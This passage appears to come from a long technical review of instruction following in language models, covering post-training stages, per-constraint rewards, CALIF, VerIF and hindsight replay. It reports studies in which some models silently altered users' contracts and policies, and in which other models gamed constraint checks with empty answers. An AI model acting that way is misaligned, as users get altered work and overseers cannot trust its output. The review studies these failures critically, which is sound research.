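All of these models have been through post-training, and the weakness remains in them to very different degrees. General ability predicts it poorly. Scores for fixed phrases did not correlate significantly with IFBench or with GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Scores for full replies had a correlation of 0.55 with IFBench, just short of statistical significance.

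Camassa and Shiller don't know why the Llama models resist so well. One possibility they suggest is that Meta put particular effort into making models obey system prompts. Meta was working on a related problem in 2023 with Ghost Attention, but the experiment doesn't test whether a similar method explains the later models' scores.

Full replies were harder to override, and two extra tests helped explain why. In one, the model had to read each question and label it with one word, as science or humanities. In the other, it had to ignore the question and write up to three sentences about a random animal or place. The one-word task was about as easy to override as the fixed phrases, while the random facts held up at least as well as the full replies. Variety in the earlier replies seems to protect the instruction, since the model can't simply copy the last one. An explanation for a six-year-old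 is varied text, so the low scores for fixed phrases probably exaggerate the risk to that kind of request.

Following the pattern may not always be a mistake, either. Given a conversation with 43 French translations, Hermes 4 wrote in its reasoning that the user had probably asked for Russian by accident, since the assistant kept using French. The user had never objected, and a person might draw the same conclusion. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) separates these possibilities more carefully. It places one sentence between an instruction and its use, and studies whether the sentence changes how the model interprets the instruction, rather than only whether the model complies.

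Misreading what the user wants can't explain every failure. In another conversation, Hermes 4 wrote in its reasoning that the earlier "EU" replies were wrong and that it should answer "USA", but it then answered "EU".

Reasoning helped a great deal overall in the only two models tested both with and without it. For full replies, it raised GPT-5.2 from 57% to 92% and Hermes 4 from 4% to 60%. For fixed phrases, it raised Hermes 4 from 2% to 68% and GPT-5.2 to 64%, from a baseline listed as 10% in one of the paper's tables and 17% in another. Both models still failed often on fixed phrases.

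### What each training stage did for Olmo

Camassa and Shiller also tested Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct after each stage of training. The last column below repeats the IFEval scores that Ettinger and colleagues published for the same stages.

| Stage | Fixed phrases, after one contrary reply | Fixed phrases, average | Full replies, after one contrary reply | Full replies, average | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
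| After SFT | 43% | 4% | 30% | 4% | 87.7 |
| After DPO | 85% | 11% | 94% | 22% | 87.3 |
| After reinforcement learning | not given | 11% | 94% | 22% | 88.8 |

After supervised fine-tuning, a model that passed almost 88% of IFEval usually stopped following an instruction once its context contained a single reply that ignored it. DPO barely changed the IFEval score but made the model far more likely to return to the instruction after one such reply. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had raised IFEval scores more reliably than DPO, but it did not improve this recovery any further.

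The demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning contain good replies throughout, so continuing in the same manner as the earlier turns is nearly always right. This training does little to teach the model that its past replies might be wrong. Training on preference pairs can teach this if the preferred answer returns to the instruction and the rejected one continues the mistake. It is unknown whether Olmo's preference data contained enough such pairs to explain the gain. DPO also introduced new prompts and answers along with a new objective, which makes the cause harder to isolate.

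The improvement was also limited to conversations with few contrary replies. With fixed phrases, the model never followed the instruction after 16 or more contrary replies, whichever training stages it had completed. With full replies, the rate of following the instruction after DPO dropped to half or less by the third contrary reply. The gain matters for a user who sees one bad answer and asks another question. In a long conversation that has already gone wrong, repeating the instruction may be more useful, since Ghost Attention relied on models responding to reminders.

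### Instructions that a model doesn't like

The content of an instruction also affects how often it holds. Across the 13 models, the instruction to say "I love being helpful" held 32% of the time, compared with 18% for "I hate being helpful". The instruction to make a true statement about the shape of the Earth held 33% of the time, compared with 23% for a false statement.

With fixed phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that agreed with its trained values or with the facts 87% of the time, and those that didn't 6% of the time. This was by far the largest gap, while Llama 3.3 70B's was only one point. The results were less regular with full replies. Kimi K2, a Chinese open model, followed the instruction to express dislike of helpfulness 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking for it.

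Camassa and Shiller attribute these differences to values learned in post-training, but they didn't compare the effect of content across Olmo's training stages. Preference training may have taught these values, because people and model judges are likely to prefer friendly and truthful answers. Supervised fine-tuning may have taught them too, because demonstrations are also mostly friendly and truthful. Some resistance to writing false statements may be desirable, though not to a user writing a character who believes the Earth is flat.

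### Silent changes to business documents

A model's own preferences can matter even when no earlier replies lead it away from the instruction. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful, clear business requests each, in 12 areas of work. The requests included drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, writing a personnel policy and updating a company's internal software.

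An answer counted as a silent override if it weakened or altered the instruction without telling the user. The measure didn't penalise open disagreement, since a model could write what the user wanted and list its concerns separately. For example, if a user asks for a contract with payment due in 90 days, a draft that says 60 days without comment would be a silent override, but one that says 90 days and adds a note recommending 60 would not.

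Claude Opus 5.5 silently overrode 42.8% of the requests, and Claude Fable 5.2 overrode 29.7%. The other 13 models together overrode 5.8%. Among those 13, Gemini 4 Neon had the highest rate at 13.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol had 12.4%, and the remaining 11 averaged about 4.5%.

In these rates, requests without a complete result count as followed. When AlShikh excluded them, the rates rose to 46.3% for Opus 5.5 and 35.8% for Fable 5.2. The difference implies that about 11 requests for Opus 5.5 and 25 for Fable 5.2 had no complete result. With either method, the gap between the two Claude models and the others is too large to be chance.

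| Area | Two Claude models | Other 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 70.8% | 19.9% |
| Sensitive personnel matters | 66.7% | 5.1% |
| Healthcare operations | 65.4% | 5.9% |
| Financial and wealth management | 65.4% | 6.5% |

These are the four areas with the widest gaps, and each Claude figure probably rests on about two dozen answers. They are also areas where a cautious writer might soften a harsh clause or add a safeguard, which fits the idea that the models put their own judgement above the user's. Such changes can be hard to score. A shortened payment period is plainly a change, but judges might disagree about whether a draft that keeps the 90 days and adds interest for late payment is an alteration or ordinary drafting. A stricter judge would raise every model's rate, but would create the gap only by treating Claude's answers differently.

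The author also appears to have a commercial interest in the result. Writer, which sells language models to businesses, lists Waseem AlShikh as its co-founder and chief technology officer, and a biography published by MIT Technology Review identifies its models as the Palmyra family. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes for the same customers. This is a reason to want an independent replication, though it doesn't show that the counts are wrong.

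AlShikh also challenged Claude over 65 of the overrides in four-turn exchanges. In 75.4% of them, Claude said explicitly that it had substituted its own judgement. In 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. A model under repeated pressure may agree with an accusation whether or not it is true, so the 75.4% is informative only if we know how often Claude says the same thing when its draft had followed the instruction.

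*Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) argues that a model's apology is not evidence of anything. The self-predictions collected by Camassa and Shiller give some support for this caution. Models correctly predicted whether they would follow an instruction or the pattern of earlier replies 83.5% of the time. But they followed the instruction in only 26.8% of those trials, so always predicting failure would have been right 73.2% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B expected to follow the instruction in 14% of trials and did so in 93%. A model's account of what it has just done may be more accurate than a prediction, but it still needs to be checked against the draft.

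The study compares finished models, so it can't identify which training stage caused the silent overrides. Preference training could produce them if judges rewarded a safer contract without checking it against the request, much as LLMBar's judges rewarded polish. Supervised fine-tuning could also produce them if the demonstrations contained unannounced improvements. A released product can also depart silently from a request for reasons outside both stages, because developers can limit a model after its main training. Breunig quotes Anthropic's description of hidden safeguards that made an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, less effective at some AI research without the user being told. The possible methods included rewriting the prompt and altering the model's internal activity. Anthropic later reversed that decision after criticism, and the safeguards had nothing to do with contracts or personnel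 policies.

If judges are the cause, targeted preference pairs could remedy the failure. Both answers in a pair could contain the same legal advice. The preferred answer would contain the clause as requested and the advice in a separate note, while the rejected answer would have the advice built into the clause. Such pairs would still allow the model to disagree, but teach it to do so explicitly. AlShikh's study measures the failure and does not test a remedy.

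## What changes when training checks each condition separately?

A model that earns a separate reward for each stated condition learns to meet more of them, including kinds it wasn't trained on. Its answers can also get worse in ways the checks don't measure. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) used this kind of training to raise one model's score on unfamiliar hard constraints from 25.5% to 44.6%, but its win rate on general requests fell from 33.5% to 21.3%.

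### From one preference to several rewards

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, in exactly three sentences, without the word "rocket". A preference pair has one label for everything. If the judge prefers a charming answer with four sentences, the model learns that the fourth sentence did no harm. With separate checks, the reward for an answer is

R = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ,

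where vᵢ is 1 if the answer meets condition i and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight that the developers give to that condition. If every weight is 1, the answer with four sentences scores at most 2 out of 3, however charming it is.

Most of this work uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simplified form of PPO that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. PPO trains an extra network to estimate the expected reward for a request. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same request and uses their average reward. If four answers earn 3, 2, 2 and 1, the average is 2. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely, and doesn't push the other two either way. The usual version also divides each difference from the average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so that small differences still produce a useful update. If every answer earns the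 same reward, the model learns nothing from the group.

### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of constraint, so they built IFBench, a test with 58 new ones. It adds these constraints to 300 previously unreleased requests from real users. The constraints include using an exact quantity of numbers and writing twice as many statements as questions. People checked that each constraint suited its request. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50% on IFBench, while some models with only 2 billion parameters had passed 80% on IFEval. Overfitting is one explanation for the gap, but the new constraints were also chosen to be challenging.

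For training, they wrote 29 more types of constraint that don't overlap with IFBench's and combined them with IFEval's. They took requests from Tülu 3's demonstrations and added several constraints to each, leaving out contradictory combinations. The model generated 16 answers per prompt, and each answer's reward was the weighted sum of its checks.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
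|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | not tested | 88.2 | not tested | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | not tested | 87.8 | not tested | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | not tested | 70.4 | not tested | 46.6 |

IFEval's constraints were in the training data, so the IFBench columns are the better evidence of a general skill. Scores there rose by 15 to 28 points. Tülu improved most on IFBench's constraints about words, from 7.0% to 48.1%, and least on counting, from 45.3% to 53.1%.

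Base models scored higher on IFBench after this training than models that had already been tuned. The base models used a template that encouraged them to reason first, and they had room for 10,240 tokens instead of the usual 2,048. Because the setups differed, the result isn't clear evidence that earlier training gets in the way. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the higher scores to the reasoning.

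More varied training data helped. Prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than prompts with fewer, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The range of numbers in the constraints also mattered. A model trained on sentence limits between 20 and 40 did worse on limits between 1 and 20 than one trained on the test's range, and training on a wider range worked at least as well as matching the test's range exactly. So the model doesn't simply learn a rule for counting sentences that works for any number.

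A separate experiment compared GRPO with DPO using the same prompts and checks. For DPO, the preferred answer met every constraint and the rejected answer broke at least one.

| Starting model | DPO, IFEval | GRPO, IFEval | DPO, IFBench | GRPO, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 76.9 | 85.8 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 79.7 | 89.7 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO scored nine or ten points higher than DPO on familiar constraints, but only 3.4 and 1.3 points higher on new ones. A difference of 1.3 points is four prompts out of 300. The answers used for DPO came from five other models, and matched pairs like those of Cheng and colleagues might have narrowed the gap on IFEval.

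IFBench scores have risen since. Olmo 3.1 32B Think reached 68.1% after its longer run of reinforcement learning, well above the 39.5% that GPT-4.1 scored in a test from late 2025. Small models still do poorly on it. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, tested in October 2026, averaged 27.0% before training on constraints and 44.9% after it. The testing company Artificial Analysis uses IFBench's constraint score as its only measure of instruction following, so developers have a reason to raise it.

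### Passing the checks without answering

A program that counts words can't check whether they answer the question. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example in which a user asks what price cut would maximise a flower shop's profit, and requires at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. Their overtrained model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never answered the question. This is reward hacking, where a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

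One experiment added a general reward model. An answer that passed at least one check gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Then trained on checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Then trained on checks and a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

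The reward model restored most of the lost quality but removed about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues call this a good balance, which is generous given the IFBench result. However, the combined version sampled only eight answers per prompt, so the reward model may not be the only reason the IFBench gain shrank.

Yoon and colleagues found the same problem in much newer models. When they asked DeepSeek V4 Pro for an explanation, three judge models gave its answer an average of 9.33 out of 10. When they also required the response to contain exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This passes the check, but the judges gave it an average of 2.00. Among the leading models they tested, those that met more constraints tended to write worse answers.

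They also compared three pairs of Olmo 3 checkpoints. In every pair, the model met more constraints after reinforcement learning than after DPO but gave worse answers. Olmo's rising IFBench scores therefore overstate how much more useful its answers became. Olmo's reinforcement learning also included other tasks, so this comparison can't show that the constraint checks caused the decline.

A more controlled experiment suggests that the checks lower quality. Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations on about 95,000 prompts with hard constraints. Average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96, and it fell in every configuration.

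Some of that fall may be unavoidable. The judges rated how well each answer dealt with the request alone, and a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word will be a poor recipe even if a careful writer produces it. But the training also made models worse at following other kinds of instruction. Qwen3 1.7B, without reasoning, met every condition in 53.8% of FollowBench requests before this training and 48.1% after it. On AdvancedIF, a benchmark with conditions written by experts, its pass rate fell from 18.1% to 12.4%.

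Yoon and colleagues explain what the checks leave out using Bayes' rule. Write x for the request without its conditions, c for the conditions and y for the answer. Then

log p(y | x, c) = log p(c | x, y) + log p(y | x) − log p(c | x).

The last term is the same for every answer. The checks stand in for the first term on the right, which is high when the answer meets the conditions. The reward leaves out log p(y | x), which is high when y is a natural answer to the request. For the answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4", the first term is high and the second is very low.

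Rewarding that second term directly also fails, because repeated phrases are easy to predict and get a high probability. The remedy, which Yoon and colleagues call CALIF, therefore sets a range. Before training, the starting model answers the request once with its conditions and once without them. CALIF calculates the average log-probability per token of both answers, given the request alone, and uses them as the lower and upper ends of the range:

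- Below the range, an answer earns only the reward from its checks.
- Within the range, it earns a bonus of 0.1 as well, provided that it meets at least one condition.
- Above the range, it earns nothing, since it may be repetitive.

With CALIF, the average IFBench score rose to 34.6% and quality stayed at 4.59. The IFBench gain was about 43% of the gain from training on checks alone. Across three benchmarks with written criteria, CALIF beat the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on checks alone beat it in 14.

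CALIF may suit some qualifiers better than others. An explanation for a six-year-old is an unusual reply to "Explain the moon landing", so even a good one could have a low probability given the request alone. If the starting model wrote an encyclopaedic answer instead, that answer would set the lower end of the range, and the child's version might not earn the bonus. The FollowBench gains suggest that this isn't a general problem, but they don't show the effect on qualifiers about the intended reader separately.

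### Rewards for soft conditions

Another way to discourage empty answers is to check their content as part of the reward. This requires a judge, as soft constraints generally do. In VerIF, a method by Peng and colleagues, code checks whether an answer meets all its hard constraints, QwQ-32B judges whether it meets all its soft ones, and the reward is the average of the two results. An answer that meets every hard constraint but misses one of five soft ones therefore gets 0.5. This reward is more detailed than a single overall preference but less detailed than a separate reward for each condition.

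The 22,000 training requests have an average of 6.2 constraints each, and about 78% of the constraints are soft. A model wrote most of the constraints by describing conditions that an existing answer already satisfied, which avoids impossible combinations. The table compares the resulting model with the finished Tülu 3, which started from the same supervised model but was trained with DPO on about 271,000 pairs and then with reinforcement learning on hard constraints.

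| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B after SFT | With VerIF | Finished Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, whole prompts | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| SysBench (system prompts) | 33.2 | 54.7 | 48.9 |
| FollowBench, individual conditions | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| CFBench (many constraint types) | 63.0 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general quality) | 7.9 | 22.0 | 39.9 |

VerIF clearly beat the ordinary recipe on IFEval and on system prompts. It did no better on FollowBench and CFBench, which cover a wider range of conditions, and people who want generally good answers would probably prefer the finished Tülu 3. But VerIF used far less data, and general quality went up instead of down. The soft conditions may explain the improvement in quality, because a model can't satisfy a judge of content and style by repeating keywords.

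When Peng and colleagues removed the judge and kept only the code, the CFBench score fell from 72 to 59. Replacing QwQ-32B as the judge with Qwen 2.5 72B, a larger model that doesn't reason first, lowered the IFEval score from 84.5 to 76.9. They suggest that checking several soft constraints in one pass requires step-by-step reasoning. That reasoning is slow, and took up about 80% of the time for each training step. A 7-billion-parameter judge that they trained on QwQ's verdicts produced an IFEval score of 80.0 with much less computation.

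Other methods give the judge a more detailed list. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) use a checklist written for each request. The checklist for the moon-landing request might include "Would a six-year-old know these words?" and "Is it only a few sentences long?" AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts, each with a rubric, or list of criteria, that typically contains six to ten items. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) report in *LIFT* that rewards based on such rubrics also improve results on other instruction-following tests. The drawback is that experts have to write these rubrics.

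Goldstein and colleagues at AI21 Labs generate the criteria automatically. Each task is to write a document with a given outline, and each condition applies to one section. One section might have to describe the first ice hockey world championship, use the word "tournament" three times and be in German. Most of the reward depends on what the sections contain, so a document that satisfies only the formatting rules scores close to zero.

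They found that training on Pyatkin and colleagues' constraints barely improved performance on these documents, often led to reward hacking, and lowered scores on AdvancedIF. Training on their own data led to much less reward hacking and didn't lower AdvancedIF scores. The improvement on their own benchmark is less surprising, since one program generated both the training tasks and the test. Their judge was Gemma 4 31B, and its judgments matched people's only moderately, scoring 0.73 out of 1 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A model could also learn to exploit that judge's mistakes.

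Strong models did better on conditions tied to a section than on conditions that applied to a whole answer. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1 on documents with an outline and 0.71 on documents without one, even though those without had far fewer conditions. Kimi K3, the best model overall, averaged 0.95 and 0.84.

### When no answer succeeds

A reward that requires every condition at once may give a model almost nothing to learn from. Suppose a request has five independent conditions and the model meets each one 30% of the time. The chance of meeting all five is

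0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24%.

A group of 16 answers then contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0024)¹⁶ ≈ 3.8%.

In the other 96% of groups, every answer scores zero, so none is above the group average and the model learns nothing from GRPO. In practice, successes tend to cluster in easier requests, so the chance that a group contains one will be higher for those requests and lower for harder ones.

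Scoring each answer by how many conditions it meets helps, because answers then get different scores. The average is 1.5 out of 5, and about one answer in six meets at least three conditions. But the total doesn't show which conditions an answer met. An answer with the right length but written for the wrong reader scores the same as the reverse. The model can also raise its score by learning to meet the easy conditions every time and ignoring the hard one.

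Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Replay Failures as Successes*, get more out of failed answers by changing the request. Their method, Hindsight Instruction Replay, works as follows:

1. Sample six answers to a request and check every condition.
2. Choose two of the failed answers.
3. Rewrite the request for each one, keeping only the conditions that the answer met.
4. Treat the answer as a success for the rewritten request and a failure for the original, and train on both.

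Suppose a model is asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in three sentences, and it writes three encyclopaedic sentences. The rewritten request would keep the three-sentence limit but not mention the six-year-old. The response then satisfies the rewritten request but not the original, as with the paired requests in *IOPO*. This teaches the model that the reader matters, but it doesn't show the model a good explanation for a child, so the model still has to produce one at some point.

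Early in training, the method favours failed answers in which the model was uncertain about its words, to encourage variety. Later it gives more weight to answers that met more of their conditions. It updates the model with a variant of Reinforce++, another reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of GRPO.

The table compares five ways of training on the same 16,000 requests. A response earns the all-or-nothing reward only if it meets every condition, while the shared reward is the fraction of conditions it meets.

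| Training | IFBench, Llama 3.2 3B | IFBench, Qwen 2.5 7B | IFBench, Qwen3 4B | FollowBench, Llama 3.2 3B | FollowBench, Qwen 2.5 7B | FollowBench, Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.8 | 26.2 | 29.9 | 58.0 | 61.5 | 76.1 |
| SFT | 24.8 | 27.9 | 31.3 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 74.9 |
| DPO | 22.1 | 25.9 | 27.9 | 61.8 | 66.7 | 78.0 |
| All-or-nothing reward | 25.3 | 31.1 | 34.1 | 60.4 | 62.3 | 77.6 |
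| Shared reward | 26.6 | 31.6 | 36.9 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 78.2 |
| Hindsight replay | 30.4 | 35.8 | 40.5 | 63.6 | 65.1 | 80.4 |

Hindsight replay came first in 20 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark, and DPO came first in the other. Each lead on IFBench is only about four points, or 12 prompts, but chance is unlikely to explain such consistent results. Choosing the failed answers at random still produced about half the lead over the shared reward on IFBench, so both the rewriting and the selection seem to contribute.

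DPO lowered every IFBench score but did well on FollowBench, where more of the conditions are soft. Its preferred answers came from GPT-5 and its rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 7B, so, as with Olmo's Think models, the pairs may have taught style more than compliance. A FollowBench judge may reward that style.

DeepSeek V3.1 judged soft conditions both during training and in the tests, which favours reinforcement learning in the comparison. That can't explain why hindsight replay beat the other two rewards, because all three used the same judge. Scores on maths, science and knowledge tests changed little, but those tests wouldn't detect the kind of empty answers that Yoon and colleagues found.

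### Training that rewards only the final answer

Reinforcement learning can also weaken instruction following if the reward doesn't measure it. In mathematics, developers often reward a model only for the right final answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) measured the side effects with MathIF, 420 maths problems that each have one to three hard constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The best of the 23 reasoning models tested, Qwen3 14B, met every constraint in 50.7% of its answers.

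They also trained four models themselves on maths problems. This table shows the results for Qwen 2.5 7B, which changed the most.

| Training | All constraints met | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| SFT on another model's reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| SFT, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| RL only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RL only, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

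Maths training reduced the number of prompts on which this model met the constraints from 67 to 32. Supervised fine-tuning on maths demonstrations caused nearly all of the drop, and reinforcement learning alone caused a smaller one, which suggests that the reward is not the only cause. The other three models started with success rates of around 10% and lost at most nine prompts, which could be due to chance.

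Fu and colleagues think that long reasoning puts the instruction too far from the answer. Three models broke more constraints when their reasoning was longer, but harder problems probably cause both. A better test was to repeat the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Qwen3 32B then met every constraint 59.3% of the time instead of 43.8%, while its maths accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could follow many of the instructions it had missed once it was reminded of them, as early versions of Llama 2 Chat could.

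In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) told ordinary models to reason step by step. IFEval scores fell for 13 of 14 models, and ComplexBench scores fell for all 14. Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval. Reasoning helped models follow structured formats and unusual keyword rules, but it hurt when they focused on the content and missed a simple limit, or added a helpful remark that broke a rule.

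Most of this evidence is about prompts rather than training. Differences between models with and without reasoning training were much smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was developed from, scored 85.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 0.4 points when its reasoning mode was on. Unlike Fu and colleagues, Li and colleagues found no meaningful link between the length of the reasoning and success. They did find that models paid less attention to the words of the constraint after reasoning, especially when reasoning had made the answer worse.

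Li and colleagues trained a classifier to decide when a model should reason, and it raised Llama 3 8B's score from 59.0% to 69.7%. That is still below the 75.2% the model scored without reasoning. Having the model review its own answer worked better in some cases. This raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 57.7% to 74.3%, above the 63.6% the model scored without reasoning.

Newer results, however, mostly show that reasoning helps models follow instructions. In the 2026 tests by Yoon and colleagues, Qwen3 1.7B passed 23.9% of AdvancedIF with reasoning switched on and 18.1% with it off. Xu and colleagues also found that reasoning helped Qwen3.5 on ComplexIF. The base models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained to reason, with rewards for meeting constraints, did better on IFBench than the tuned models that answered directly. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. A model seems to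 lose track of conditions when its training doesn't reward keeping track of them, and the training of more recent models often does.

The same thing can happen to agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two coding models whose final training stage rewarded them mainly for code that passed its tests. Poolside found that without specific training on instructions, models tended to miss conditions in the system message, such as limits on which tools to use. More than half of the coding tasks earned no reward because the model broke such a condition before its code was evaluated, even though the code may have been good.

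Poolside tried to fix this with better demonstrations. It generated new system messages with extra requirements for each coding task, then collected examples in which a model completed the task and met the requirements. A judge model split each system message into separate requirements and scored them one by one. Poolside reports that this data improved both instruction following and the share of coding tasks solved in its experiments, but gives no figures. The checks it lists for the final stage cover malformed tool calls, giving up early, running out of time and failing the tests. None covers the system message, so the models apparently had to learn its requirements from the demonstrations and retain them through the reinforcement learning that followed.
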